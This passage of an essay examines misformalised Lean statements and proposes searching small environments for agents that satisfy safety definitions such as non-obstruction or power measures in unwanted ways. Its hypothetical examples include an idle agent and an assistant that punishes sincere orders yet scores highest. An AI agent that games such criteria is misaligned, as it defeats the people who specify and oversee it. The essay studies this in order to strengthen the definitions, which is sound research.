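Bloom explained the difference in a thread among Lean users, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős posed in two fairly obscure 1997 collections, and Bloom put its difficulty at the level of a mathematical competition. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had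 noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem.

Bloom's account doesn't support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' description of this as a misformalisation. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't need it. The formal statement otherwise matched a published question. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it, but Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. Bloom also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

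### How often formal statements are wrong

*Formal Conjectures*, by Firsching and colleagues, describes a collection of Lean statements of the same name, many of them open problems. By the time of the paper, the collection held 7,559 statements, and contributors had fixed 291 misformalisations. In nearly half of these, the translator had left out a hypothesis, chosen the wrong quantifier or otherwise misrepresented the source. Another third came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and operators. In an audit of 100 statements with known answers, 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these were slightly different problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

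Older collections have faults too. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found 16 unprovable problems in miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at the level of school competitions, and others that the translators had made much too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Just over half of the 398 came from one benchmark, mostly because its files contained unproved assumptions that a prover could cite. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141, or about one for every 40 problems. The same fault can appear in several versions of a benchmark, so the totals are not error rates.

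The highest error rate comes from the most advanced mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the statements. The rate may be higher partly because these audits were more thorough than any check of the school problems.

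A weakened statement raises a prover's score and is like a criterion with a degenerate satisfier, while an unprovable statement lowers the score and is like a criterion that no agent can meet. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 unprovable statements with certified faults, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

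Provers are now used to find such faults. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and to disprove statements across the collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations. One draft required an infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain size needs *exactly* a countable infinity of colours, if neighbouring points must differ in colour. No graph can qualify, because deleting all the edges of a subgraph leaves one that needs only a single colour. Readers of the Erdős website spotted this. AlphaProof found a trivial solution even for subgraphs that keep all their edges. The website had copied a later paper's wording, and a 1968 paper turned out to have "at most" instead.

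Contributors also write tests for their definitions, small statements that must hold if the definition is correct. These tests and other supporting facts about definitions make up 36 per cent of the collection. Someone who defined a safe agent in Lean could similarly prove that the idle agent fails the definition and the intended agent meets it. That would guard against known bad agents, but finding new ones requires a search.

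### What a search over agents would need

A program that searches for degenerate satisfiers must start from a finite class of environments. If each action in each state leads to exactly one next state, there are $s^{sa}$ environments with *s* states and *a* actions. That is 729 for three states and two actions, and 65,536 for four states and two actions.

An exhaustive search also has to run through the policies. If a policy depends only on the present state, there are $a^s$ of them for $a$ actions and $s$ states, which is manageable. But an agent that prepares something now and exploits it later needs memory. With two possible observations at each step and three actions, a policy for three steps must specify 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 choices, so there are $3^{14}$ policies, about 4.8 million. For four steps there are 30 choices and about 200 trillion policies. Trying them all works only in very small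 worlds, and larger ones require a solver or a learning algorithm that concentrates on promising candidates.

The criterion must take a form that the program can evaluate. Expected utilities and the effects of interventions are easy to compute exactly in a small causal model. Conditions that must hold for every utility function are harder to check, because there are infinitely many utility functions. If the human's behaviour is fixed, the difference in expected utility between running the agent and shutting it down is a weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes. If those utilities lie between −1 and 1, there is always a worst case in which each is exactly −1 or 1, so the program has to try only $2^n$ combinations for *n* outcomes. In Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, however, people with different goals behave differently, so the program also needs a planner to predict what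 they would do.

Finally, the program needs a usefulness score that isn't part of the criterion. It can then list the policies that meet the criterion and sort them by this score. Idle agents will tend to score about 0, and harmful ones will tend to score lower if the score also penalizes harm.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a machine search for unwanted satisfiers of a definition from agent theory, either in a proof assistant or with a language model. Holtman's simulator and the gridworld experiments tested designs the researchers had already chosen, and the eight policies for a chatbot are few enough to enumerate by hand.

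Such a search could find a fault in Harms's measure of power. In the town where the mayor orders a garden or a library, an assistant picks an outcome for each of the four combinations of wish and order. With two outcomes there are $2^4=16$ assistants, and the obedient one scores highest. Adding the poisoned wasteland as a third outcome gives $3^4=81$ assistants, and the one that punishes sincere orders scores highest. A computer could score all 81 in an instant, but it would find the fault only if whoever set up the town had thought to include an outcome that is terrible for everybody.

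An unwanted satisfier found in a small environment is usually enough to refute a definition, because a definition meant for all environments must also work in small ones. Finding none proves little, since the fault may appear only in more complex environments.

Isabelle, another proof assistant, already has two tools that search for counterexamples to a conjecture. Nitpick translates the conjecture into a simpler logic and uses a solver to look for a small counterexample, while Quickcheck tries random values. One could give them the conjecture "every policy that meets this criterion does at least as well as shutdown". According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, such methods are harder to adapt to Lean because of its richer type system. A language model could also play the breaker in ARC's builder-and-breaker procedure and propose agents for a program to check.

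### Who decides that a satisfier is unwanted

A program can prove that an agent meets a criterion, but whether the agent is unwanted depends on the informal desideratum. A search uses a usefulness score in place of that judgement. The score is much easier to write for a town with three possible outcomes than for the world, but even for the town, a person had to decide that the wasteland should score −90.

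Mathematicians have encountered the same limit. Graders in one project found 137 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Joseph Myers said that formalising the solutions could help separate the flawed ones from the correct ones, but would do little to show whether the results were interesting.

A language model could make this judgement instead, which is attractive mainly because few people would want to read through 4,833 warnings. Models have also become good at finding faults. Browning and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit their 50 statements after mathematicians had finished reviewing them. Besides the 11 mistakes in the Lean versions, the models found seven published papers in which a missing assumption, usually a trivial one, made the theorem false. In the prompt, the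 team encouraged the models to try proving or disproving special cases, so that they could support a complaint with evidence a person could check. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had found another mistake in the statements.

The case against starts with tests of somewhat older models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known faults. It caught 91 per cent of the faults, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. At those rates, checking statements with 100 faults would produce 91 correct alarms and about 290 false ones, which would waste somebody's time. Models can also be too lenient and let wrong statements through. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a system for translating mathematics into Lean was 97 per cent accurate when language models judged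 its output, but 67 per cent accurate when a Lean expert did. Newer models would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

A more serious difficulty is that there is no paper to check a safe agent against. Browning's auditors had a paper to compare each statement with, and Browning and colleagues asked its authors when the meaning was unclear. A model that judges whether an agent is unwanted has to predict what people would think of it, and people may not recognise an agent as harmful if the harm is hard to see.

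This matters most if nobody checks the model's judgements. Suppose a program finds a satisfier, a model flags it as unwanted, the program adds a clause to exclude it, and the process repeats until the model flags nothing more. The final definition then excludes everything the model could recognise as bad, but it may still admit bad agents that the model failed to recognise.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that models flag suspicious statements and people make the final decision. For definitions of agents, this might take people little time. In the mayor's town, someone would have to look at only the highest-scoring of the 81 assistants.
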